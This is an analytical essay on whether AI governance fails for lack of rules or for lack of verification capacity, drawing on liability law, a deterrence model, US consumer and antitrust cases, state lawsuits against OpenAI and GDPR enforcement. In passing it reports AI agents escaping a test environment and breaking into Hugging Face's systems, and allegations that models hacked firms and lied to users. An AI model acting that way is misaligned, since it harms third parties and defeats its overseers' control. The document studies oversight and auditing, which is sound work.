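# Whether AI safety governance is limited by rules or by verification capacity

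## The two claims and how to test them

AI safety governance consists of the laws, public agencies and private checks that societies use to try to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. The harms vary widely. A hiring tool may turn down older applicants more often than younger ones with the same record. A chatbot may encourage a teenager to self-harm. A very capable model may help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or, as some researchers fear, build a biological weapon. The European Union proposed the first major AI law in 2021, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) reports that American state legislatures had over a thousand AI bills by the middle of 2025. Many people who study the subject still think that harmful systems go unchecked, but they disagree about why.

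Some hold that the law does not forbid harmful conduct by AI companies, or gives nobody the power to act on it. Others hold that the law is mostly sufficient, but that governments and auditors lack the staff, access and methods to find out whether companies obey it. The first view implies that parliaments should write new statutes. The second implies that the money should go to inspectors, computing power and research on measurement, because nobody could check whether companies obeyed a new statute either.

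### The case that rules are missing

Liability law, which makes whoever wrongfully causes harm pay for it, developed around products that behave consistently and accidents with a traceable cause. An AI model learns its behaviour from data. One company trains it, another builds an application on it, a third uses the application, and the victim has to show which of them is responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes a growing body of legal scholarship that finds both fault-based and strict liability (which requires no proof of fault) structurally inadequate for such systems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the matter uncertain, for much the same reasons.

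The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the political version of the argument in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects to people who treat that as a reason not to regulate. He thinks liability is pointless without regulation suited to AI.

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, collected 559 American federal court opinions in disputes where AI played a part. Judges mostly applied doctrines older than the technology, and the results depended more on which harms existing statutes recognise than on where AI had done harm. Yu and Hutson found no litigation over the safety or certification of AI systems. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and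 China and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

Others defend existing law, meaning law that was not written for AI but applies to it, such as consumer protection, discrimination, product liability and data protection law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that tort, contract and criminal law already cover new technology because they apply to harms rather than to machines. On this view, legislators who write an AI-specific statute, one whose duties apply specifically to AI systems or their developers, have to predict how the technology will develop. The largest companies help them make that prediction, and the rule stays in force after the facts behind it have changed. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case and quotes Rohit Chopra, then head of the American consumer finance regulator: "There is no AI exemption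 to the laws on the books."

Confidence in ordinary law extends beyond the right. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of seeking their own regulator, immunity from the law against collusion and the removal of state laws, which would free them from rules that bind everyone else. But neither Teachout's complaint nor Dickinson's defence amounts to a claim that verification is the problem, because someone can think both that the law is adequate and that courts will establish the facts well enough without help.

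### The case that checks are missing

The further step is clearest in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, in which Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, looks at two new state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but neither has a mechanism for checking in advance that the companies do what they have written. Ball compares this to a country that makes Walmart publish its income but has no accountants to audit the figure. When OpenAI released a model soon after SB 53 took effect, a campaign group alleged within a day that the company had broken the law. No trusted body existed to settle the question, so people argued about it online.

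In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball argues that private bodies should do this work instead of the government, perhaps under government licence. He says it needs technical experts on salaries far above public pay scales, large amounts of computing power at short notice, and freedom to invent new kinds of audit. Ball discloses that he advises organisations that promote such audits, holds a small stake in an AI insurance start-up, and was about to join OpenAI. He also concedes a good deal to the other side by listing safety standards, cybersecurity rules and testing requirements that do not exist for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. When he made the list, he opposed writing these rules because he doubted that anybody knew enough to write them well.

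Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Frontier AI Auditing*, finding that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of assurance for audits, which are independent checks against stated criteria that end in a conclusion others can rely on. The best practice they found in AI reaches the lowest level. The two highest are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The claim about verification capacity is strongest here, because a statute cannot by itself supply a method that nobody has invented.

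*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers broader but weaker support. It compares 24 countries and finds that institutions and organisation are the most developed part of AI governance, ahead of technical evaluation, verification and accountability. The support is weaker because the comparison relies on public information about governance arrangements, and a country may have an impressive arrangement that has never detected a problem.

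### From duty to sanction

A rule affects conduct through a chain of steps, and a failure at any of them can leave a harm without consequences.

| Step | What has to exist | Name for the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | A legal duty that covers the conduct | Rule constraint |
| Power | A body with jurisdiction and the power to act | Rule constraint |
| Access | A way for that body, or an auditor, to get the evidence | Verification constraint |
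| Method | A test or procedure that turns the evidence into an established fact | Verification constraint |
| Sanction | A penalty that somebody imposes, that survives appeal and that the company pays | Enforcement constraint |

The duty can apply before or after harm. Most liability law applies only after someone has been harmed. A duty before harm requires a company to assess, test, document or report whether or not anyone has been hurt. Countries can fall behind on the power step. By the deadline of August 2025, only eight of the European Union's 27 member states had formally designated the national bodies that were to enforce its AI Act, according to Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*. The access and method steps both depend on verification capacity, meaning the people, money, access and measuring methods that a regulator, institute or auditor can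 use to check a claim about an AI system.

Most cases have more than one weak step. The binding constraint is the one where a fix would improve the outcome even if the others stayed the same.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

The standard economic account of why penalties deter comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker supposes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Let $Y$ be the gain from the offence, $f$ the money value of the punishment, $p$ the probability of conviction and $U$ the value the offender puts on an amount of money. The expected utility of the offence is

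$$pU(Y-f) + (1-p)U(Y).$$

For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average result, this reduces to $Y - pf$, so the offence is worthwhile whenever the gain $Y$ exceeds the expected sanction $pf$.

Becker uses a single probability. Splitting it along the chain, which is an extension of the model and not part of it, gives

$$E = d \times q \times s \times F.$$

Here $d$ is the probability that an authority detects a breach, $q$ the probability that it can prove a breach it has detected, $s$ the probability that the sanction for a proven breach survives, and $F$ the size of the sanction. Each probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded, so the steps need not be independent.

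Suppose, with invented numbers throughout, that a company would save €3 million by skipping a legally required safety test, and that the fine for skipping it is €50 million. The regulator has a 40 percent chance of detecting the violation and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of proving it. If the company is fined, the fine has a 50 percent chance of surviving a legal challenge. The company therefore has a 2 percent chance of paying, which makes the expected fine €1 million. It skips the test because the expected fine is less than the €3 million it would save.

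| Factor | Invented starting value | Expected sanction if it doubles | Expected sanction if it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.4 | €2 million | €2.5 million |
| Proof | 0.1 | €2 million | €10 million |
| Survival | 0.5 | €2 million | €2 million |
| Size of fine | €50 million | €2 million | does not apply |

Doubling any factor has the same effect, because the formula multiplies them, but some factors have much more room to rise than others. Perfect detection alone would still leave the expected sanction below the €3 million that the company saves, and so would a perfect record on appeal. Raising the chance of proof above 0.3 would be enough on its own, as would a fine above €150 million. A bottleneck can therefore mean either a factor near zero or the factor that is easiest to raise. These may be different factors, because a legislature can change the maximum fine by amending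 one number, while better proof may take years of hiring and research.

If any one of the conditions for deterrence is missing entirely, spending on the others achieves nothing. For example, if courts annul every fine, an agency that detects and proves every breach still deters nobody. The same is true if the law imposes no duty, because there is then no breach to prove. If two conditions are missing, supplying only one changes nothing, so neither is a binding constraint in the strict sense, and a government has to supply both together.

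Becker's model also provides an argument against hiring more inspectors. Catching offenders uses up resources, whereas a fine mostly transfers money. If offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is therefore to let the probability of conviction fall close to zero and raise the punishment to match. For AI, this would mean very few inspections and enormous fines. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, which limits the threat where the possible harm is largest. For people who like risk, raising the probability of conviction deters more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, and the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. Becker cites studies of seven American felonies in which probability usually had the larger effect. It is an open question whether this holds for the boards of AI companies.

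### Access as a legal right

The main objection to separating rules from verification is that verification requires access, which can itself depend on rules. Tax inspectors can read a company's books because a statute lets them. If AI inspectors cannot see a company's models, perhaps it is because no statute lets them.

Hadfield makes this argument in detail. She writes that governments know largely what companies have chosen to disclose about advanced models. American law requires registration of cars, pesticides and medical devices, but not of AI models as such. She proposes a confidential government register in which developers would record a model's size, training data, tests and known risks. They would not have to pass any test to register. Commercial buyers would have to check the registration, and the government could suspend it to halt a dangerous model. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) similarly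 argues that enforcement of existing AI regulation often falters for lack of evidence, because requirements for transparency and model access are weak or absent. Even the private verifiers that Ball favours might depend on legislation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the American Congress that would establish licensed organisations to do this work.

Ball replies that a contract could serve the same purpose. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that has not passed an outside check. Contracts already provide some access, but Brundage and colleagues describe the terms as bespoke and rarely public, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

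A recent incident shows what such terms can look like. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The incident also did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, which covers only a narrow class of "critical safety incidents". It can be cited as evidence that the rules are too weak, because no report was required, or that verification is, because the investigators could not query the main model.

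Rules also depend on verification. Hadfield observes that governments have not specified how developers should conduct red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to expose dangerous behaviour, because there is no settled science on which tests to require or what result is acceptable. A duty to test adequately has little content until someone can measure whether testing is adequate.

The categories overlap, as the objection says, but they are still useful. We can distinguish them by asking whether the investigators could have settled the question if they had held a legal right to everything they wanted. If so, the binding constraint was the missing right, which caused the lack of access. If they would still have lacked the people or a reliable test, the constraint was verification capacity, and a law granting access alone would not have been enough.

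### What would count as evidence

Totals of fines and judgments are not very informative by themselves. Only 22 of the 559 opinions in Yu and Hutson's collection concerned discrimination or civil rights. Few AI systems may discriminate, or victims may never learn of the discrimination, be unable to prove it, or find that no statute covers it. Settlements also often leave no opinion. Individual cases are more informative if one can see at which step each stopped.

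A case supports the rule claim when the facts are clear but nothing is done because an agency lacks jurisdiction or a court finds that no statute recognises the harm. A new statute that changed companies' conduct without any new inspectors would be stronger evidence. The claim weakens each time an agency uses a law older than the technology to stop harmful conduct.

Cases support the verification claim when the duty was clear and the agency competent, but the breach came to light only through a leak, a journalist or the company's own admission. The best evidence would be an agency that began to find breaches it used to miss after it received more staff or access under unchanged law. An agency that had proof of a breach and did nothing would count against the claim. If a court annuls a fine because the proof was too thin or the agency lacked jurisdiction, the failure occurred before enforcement,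 even though it looks like an enforcement constraint.

The answer may also differ between everyday harms and catastrophic risks. A discriminatory hiring tool makes thousands of decisions that an outsider with enough data can count, and discrimination law already covers employers. Goyal and colleagues tested what an auditor needs by training small neural networks as auditors and varying their size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of a model's internals they could see. When the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals. Internal access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had substituted a false answer to an auditor's query. Some internal access was also crucial for detecting lies by language models, though deeper access added little. The fairness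 experiment used small classifiers and synthetic data, so it is at best a rough guide to auditing a commercial hiring system. Together, the results suggest that an auditor of everyday harms can sometimes make up for poor access with more data and computing power, and that an auditor worried about a deceptive model or developer is less able to do so.

Legal protection against catastrophic risks has to come from duties that apply before any harm occurs. Compensation after a disaster may exceed everything the company owns, and before the disaster there is no victim to bring a case. An inspector therefore has to judge whether a company met its duty without an injury as evidence.

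## American law applied to AI without an AI statute

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and defenders of existing law oppose passing one. Their position is easiest to judge market by market, because existing law clearly covers some of what AI systems do but not the rest.

### The common-law argument

ChatGPT once stated, falsely, that the Australian mayor Brian Hood had gone to prison for bribery. No employee of OpenAI wrote the sentence, but Dickinson argues that defamation law has never required a defendant to write the words. It requires the defendant to publish a false and damaging statement and to be at fault, typically through carelessness. In 1983 a Georgia court applied this principle to a phone company whose directory misprinted a garage's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". An AI developer can similarly be at fault by designing a model badly or by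 leaving a false statement in circulation after someone has pointed it out.

Accidents are harder for the law to handle. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that does not exist and hits another vehicle, the cause may be a line of code, the training data or an interaction between several systems. Dickinson concedes that even a detailed investigation may fail to find the cause, and cites the investigation of a fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. An injured person who cannot prove that somebody was at fault normally recovers no damages.

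In Dickinson's account, courts can leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance, or impose strict liability. They can also use an old doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under it, if accidents of that kind ordinarily happen only through negligence, the defendant has to show that it took care. A federal court let lawsuits over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a specific software bug.

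Dickinson describes another test, proposed by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all the humans and machines that do the same task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers cover 90 percent of all miles and injure two people per million miles, while automated cars cover the rest and injure one. Weighted by distance, the average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. An automated system that injures 1.5 people per million miles would pass, although it is worse than the typical automated car. A court needs accident statistics to apply this test, but it doesn't need an explanation of why a car swerved.

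A change in the rules can sometimes substitute for verification capacity. If the burden of proof moves to the defendant, more victims win their cases without any new inspectors. But courts have to be willing to move it. As Dickinson acknowledges, American product liability law has drifted back towards negligence in design cases, and plaintiffs must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. For a large neural network, showing this may take expertise that plaintiffs lack.

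The Cato Institute adds examples from regulated professions. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, issued a notice about AI that created no new duties and referred firms to existing rules. Courts have punished lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented. These examples are convincing, but they are easy cases. A judge can look up a citation in a minute, and the lawyer who signed the brief is responsible for it. Cato also accepts that some old rules fit AI badly, which is why the Department of Transportation has considered amending its own for autonomous vehicles.

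### Housing, employment, lending and insurance

*Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) reviews what American law already covers in each of the main consumer markets. The table gives its findings for four of them, as the law stood in September 2025.

| Market | What the law already covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Discrimination by tenant-screening tools, whether intended or not | Whether landlords who share pricing software are colluding |
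| Employment | Discrimination by race, sex, religion, national origin, disability or age over 40 | Whether workers can fully use privacy rights over the data that employers feed to AI tools |
| Lending | Discriminatory credit decisions, and refusals without specific reasons | Any general duty to audit a model or assess its impact |
| Insurance | Unfair discrimination, including any direct use of race, religion or national origin | Proxy discrimination in most states, tests of accuracy, and telling customers that AI was involved |

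Housing and employment law reach furthest because both recognise disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless the practice has an adequate justification. The doctrine suits AI well because a model has no intentions for a court to examine. The Supreme Court has upheld it for housing, and the main federal law against employment discrimination also includes it. Some states go further. Illinois, for example, also protects tenants from discrimination based on age, marital status and sexual orientation.

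Long before AI, lenders had to explain why they refused someone credit. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned them that they must give specific reasons even when an algorithm made the decision. A lender that cannot explain why its model refused an applicant therefore breaks the law, whether or not the model is biased. Such a rule is useful to a regulator with few technical staff, because reading the lender's letter to the applicant is much easier than examining the model.

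In insurance, the constraint is the rules themselves, and better auditing would not remove it. An insurer may not charge people more because of their religion, but in most states it may use other data that happens to predict religion, which lawyers call proxy discrimination. Most insurance laws also forbid only intentional discrimination. Even if an inspector with unlimited access proved that a pricing model tracks religion through postcodes and shopping habits, in much of the country the insurer would have done nothing illegal.

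No state or federal law requires insurers to test whether their models are accurate. Many states do require insurers to give a reason for denying a claim, and many require a medical expert to review denials of health claims. About half the states have adopted a model bulletin under which insurers tell regulators that they use AI. As of September 2025, no state required insurers to tell customers that AI had set a price or reviewed a claim, and customers who don't know AI was used have little reason to suspect the model.

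Babwah Brennen and colleagues also looked at misinformation, where the gap is different because a legislature cannot fill it with a better statute. The First Amendment protects most false speech, with exceptions such as fraud and defamation, and a federal judge blocked California's ban on election deepfakes in 2024.

### Law that acts after the harm

In addition to these specialised laws, every state has a general consumer protection statute, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version. These statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices in language broad enough to cover almost any technology. Babwah Brennen and colleagues find that such statutes are typically reactive. The statutes do not require a company to audit an algorithm, disclose its training data or assess its likely effects, so there may be no enforcement until someone has suffered a harm that the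 statute recognises.

Dickinson thinks this is the right order, and wants innovation to go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm. He uses early elevator laws as a cautionary example. They prescribed details such as rope strength, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

The prospect of liability can still deter a company from causing harm, as in Becker's model, but only if victims find out that they were harmed. A job applicant whom an algorithm turned down sees only her own rejection, and a pattern of bias is visible only in the employer's or the software vendor's data. Liability can even discourage testing, because a company that tests its model and finds a bias has created a document that a plaintiff may later obtain.

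Consumer law contains something close to a duty to test, but only for companies that make claims. The FTC has long held that advertisers need evidence for an objective claim before they make it. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. Independent tests found that it was 53 percent accurate on general content. The FTC needed no AI statute to bring the case. One test was enough to refute the claim because it was a number, but a claim that a chatbot is safe is much harder to check.

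### The states against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint makes ten claims over more than 80 pages, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

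The *Complaint* by the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) relies mainly on the state's consumer protection act. Under Florida case law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT to families as safe while knowing that it could encourage self-harm and give dangerous advice. It also alleges that OpenAI's advertising falsely claimed that the company tested its models adequately. In its negligence claim, Florida argues that OpenAI had a duty of care and breached it by testing too little.

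Florida can easily prove what OpenAI told the public, because the advertisements are public, but it needs internal evidence to prove what the company knew and how well it tested. The complaint therefore makes its allegations about public statements from the state's own knowledge and all the others "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what they believe but cannot yet prove. Some of its material comes from journalists and researchers, including a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than a hundred people and a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. A state that has to build its case this way has a clear duty to enforce the law but limited access to the facts, as the verification claim would predict.

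States can demand documents before they sue. After the break-in at Hugging Face came to light in July 2026, attorneys general from fifteen states (2026) wrote to Sam Altman about it on 3 August. The Alabama Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), then announced a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents, data and information under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. New York and California are leading another investigation. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*, New York has demanded records on advertising, user engagement, health data, minors and the internal policies that govern OpenAI's models. States therefore already have a legal right of access once they suspect a breach of consumer law, but their lawyers may not be able to judge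 a safety evaluation when they receive one.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The core allegation, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, is that OpenAI marketed its products as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also blame the company for models that hacked into other firms and lied to users.

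OpenAI has publicly responded that it has built protections for children and keeps improving them. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before then. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections do not work as intended.

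OpenAI's legal defences are clearer in private lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that it is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow in the litigation is also contesting a free speech defence. If courts accept that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims may fail. The deception claims would probably survive, because Florida's act covers services as well as goods and the alleged wrong is what the company said.

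So far the parties in Florida's suit against OpenAI have mostly disputed which court should hear it. The case was in federal court over the summer, and Breckenridge (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that the state was trying to return it to state court. One complication was that Florida cites the federal children's privacy law as a standard of unfairness under state law. That federal law requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court because, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the federal court had no jurisdiction over such claims and federal law had not completely displaced them.

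Later that month Florida asked for an order to halt the development of new models (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports more precisely that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the other states want a court to restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted these requests would create a duty that applies before any harm occurs, which the statutes themselves do not contain. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a model is aligned, and no consumer statute provides one.

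The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. Florida's act allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. According to the complaint, tens of thousands of Floridian users are under 13. If a court found one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, or about 0.02 percent of the complaint's $850 billion valuation of OpenAI. Counting each conversation as a violation would produce a far larger sum.

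States can win large settlements and safety commitments from companies without a new statute. In August 2026, after a trial had begun, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' addiction to social media, and to stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Those measures bind only Meta.

### Rent-setting software

Many American landlords use software that analyses data from competing landlords and recommends what rent to charge. The Biden administration estimated that the resulting coordination cost tenants in affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The Justice Department, several states and private plaintiffs sued RealPage, the best-known vendor.

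Their main legal tool is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law of 1890, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Two landlords who agree by phone to fix their rents break the law, but two who charge the same rent after reading each other's advertisements do not. Landlords who feed private data into the same program and follow its advice fall between these cases, and Babwah Brennen and colleagues report that the standards for proving collusion through an algorithm are still developing.

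Plaintiffs therefore look for evidence that the landlords understood what they were joining. In its sales material, the vendor may promise higher rents if competitors take part. Contracts show who shared which data, and usage logs show how often landlords accepted the recommended price. RealPage argues that each landlord decides alone and can reject the recommendation.

To tell whether the obstacle is the rule or verification, suppose investigators had every message and log. If they found a hidden understanding among the landlords, the obstacle had been verification. But they might find only that many landlords had separately bought the same program. The law might not cover that conduct even though rents rose, and the obstacle would then be the rule.

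San Francisco, Philadelphia and Jersey City have passed ordinances that prohibit or restrict rent-setting software that relies on competitors' non-public data. These ordinances make violations much easier to verify, because an enforcer no longer has to prove an agreement among landlords and instead has to prove what data the software used, which can be established from the program and its records.

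The federal case against RealPage relied on existing law. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a settlement, subject to a judge's approval, under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current non-public data to set rents. It could train its models on competitors' non-public data only if the data was at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no fine to the federal government, so the settlement would impose no penalty to deter other vendors.

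### Lost staff and decisions not to enforce

Federal agencies used to maintain that existing laws applied to AI. The CFPB said so about credit, the Justice Department about tenant screening, and the housing department about discriminatory effects. Their position changed in 2025, for separate reasons that are easy to confuse.

Some of the change is a loss of staff. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to shrink the agency from about 1,300 employees to about 1,100. The FTC's staff handle everything from mergers to telephone fraud, so only a small share ever worked on AI. The CFPB tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees in April 2025, but a federal judge blocked the layoffs.

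But two months before those layoffs, the CFPB's acting director had told the staff to stop nearly all their work. They were still employed and still had their powers and files, which the agency had decided not to use.

The government also decided to change its policy on disparate impact. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. As Babwah Brennen and colleagues point out, an executive order cannot change a statute or a Supreme Court precedent, and this one does not change state laws. It can change which cases the government brings. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, would close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The workers could still sue. In November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine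 from its equal credit rules, which would narrow the rules themselves, not just their enforcement.

The FTC provides the clearest example. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases, including one against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed fake customer reviews. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering the feature. In December 2025 the Commission cancelled the order, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation in AI. The Commission had already finished the case, so it cancelled the order because it had changed its mind about the law, not because it lacked staff or access. It was still bringing AI cases, such as the one against Workado, but had narrowed its interest to companies that deceive their own customers.

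The Rytr case fits poorly with both claims about AI safety, because the constraint was enforcement. More auditors would not have kept the order in force, and the same agency might also have failed to enforce a new statute.

State attorneys general have filled part of the gap despite their small staffs. They share the work by filing coordinated suits, and Florida has also hired a private firm. Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* lists three lawyers from Keller Postman alongside six from the attorney general's office. Outside firms can supply litigators quickly, but it is less clear that they can supply people who can evaluate a frontier model.

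### What private lawsuits can uncover

A private plaintiff whose case survives the first attempts to dismiss it can use discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Agencies can legally get nearly all of the same information and are usually better placed to do so, because they can issue subpoenas before filing a case, while a plaintiff needs enough facts to avoid dismissal before seeing the company's files.

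Private suits are useful mainly because people can bring them when regulators don't act. A worker can pursue a disparate impact claim after the federal agency has closed it. A bereaved family may have their child's conversations with a chatbot, which no regulator would otherwise see. Evidence presented at trial also becomes public, while much of what an agency collects stays confidential.

Discovery can force an AI company to disclose large amounts of data. In a copyright suit by news publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles. A sample of that size could also show how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, but plaintiffs may generally use such material only for their own case.

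States still obtain some of what private parties uncover. Florida's complaint quotes private diary entries by OpenAI's president about turning the organisation into a business. The entries became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, where the president had to read them to a jury. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites lawsuits by parents who say that ChatGPT encouraged a child's suicide or gave a teenager fatal advice about drugs.

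Discovery covers only records that already exist. If a company never measured how its model treats older applicants, a plaintiff can ask for the raw data and pay an expert to analyse it, but no court can order the company to hand over results from a test it never ran. General consumer law imposes no duty to test, so the companies that tested least may have the least to disclose.

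## The enforcement record of Europe's data protection authorities

European data protection law imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs, which American consumer law lacks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect across the European Union on 25 May 2018 and applies to nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, before it uses such data, and it has to tell people how it uses the data. It also has to assess risky uses in advance and consult the regulator if the assessment shows a high risk. These rules cover any developer that trains a model on Europeans' personal data, although legislators did not write them for chatbots. If missing rules are the main reason companies escape sanctions, sanctions should have been hard to escape under the GDPR.

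### One lead authority per company

Every member state has a data protection authority (DPA), and Germany has several. A DPA can investigate an organisation, reprimand it, order it to change what it does, ban a use of data or impose a fine. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, the maximum fine is 4 percent of a company's annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

Cross-border cases go through the one-stop-shop, in which the lead authority is the DPA of the country where the company has its main European establishment. *Clarity in action* (2026), the annual report of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes the steps. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other DPAs concerned, which can object. If it rejects their objections, the EDPB, on which all the DPAs sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision. In an emergency, a DPA can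 act alone on its own territory, but only for three months.

Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, and Amazon's is in Luxembourg. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, points out in *5 years* (2023) that no other DPA can intervene against such a company until the lead authority produces a draft decision. That can take a long time. noyb filed complaints about advertising on Meta's platforms on the day the GDPR took effect, and the Irish DPA decided them four and a half years later, after the Board had overturned its first draft. A company with no establishment in the Union has no lead authority, so each DPA can proceed against it separately.

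### How often a case ends in a fine

The best-known measure of GDPR enforcement comes from noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), which used the Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023 to calculate that 1.3 percent of cases before DPAs ended in a fine. The share ranged from 6.84 percent in Slovakia to 0.03 percent in the Netherlands. noyb is an interested party, since its own complaints led to almost 40 percent of the total value of GDPR fines up to 2023.

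The share of violations that go unpunished could be higher or lower than 98.7 percent, because the denominator counts complaints and the investigations that DPAs opened on their own initiative, not confirmed violations. DPA staff report that many complaints are trivial or unfounded. If a thousand people complain about the same cookie banner and the DPA fines the company once, the fine rate is 0.1 percent, although the DPA has punished the only offender. Some complaints from 2023 may still lead to fines, and others ended with an order or a settlement. However, the calculation also leaves out violations that nobody noticed, which all went unpunished.

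A fine of a few hundred euros also counts as much toward the rate as a fine of a billion. Comparing noyb's rates with the Board's figures for 2025 shows how much this matters.

| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Fines in 2025 | Total in 2025 | Average fine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 542 | €0.47 million | €865 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 81 | €0.78 million | €9,700 |
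| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 0.10% | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |

Ireland and France are near the bottom of noyb's ranking, yet they accounted for 88 percent of the value of fines imposed in 2025. The annual report's country figures add up to 2,161 fines worth €1.161 billion across Europe, but its text gives a total of €1.146 billion and does not explain the difference.

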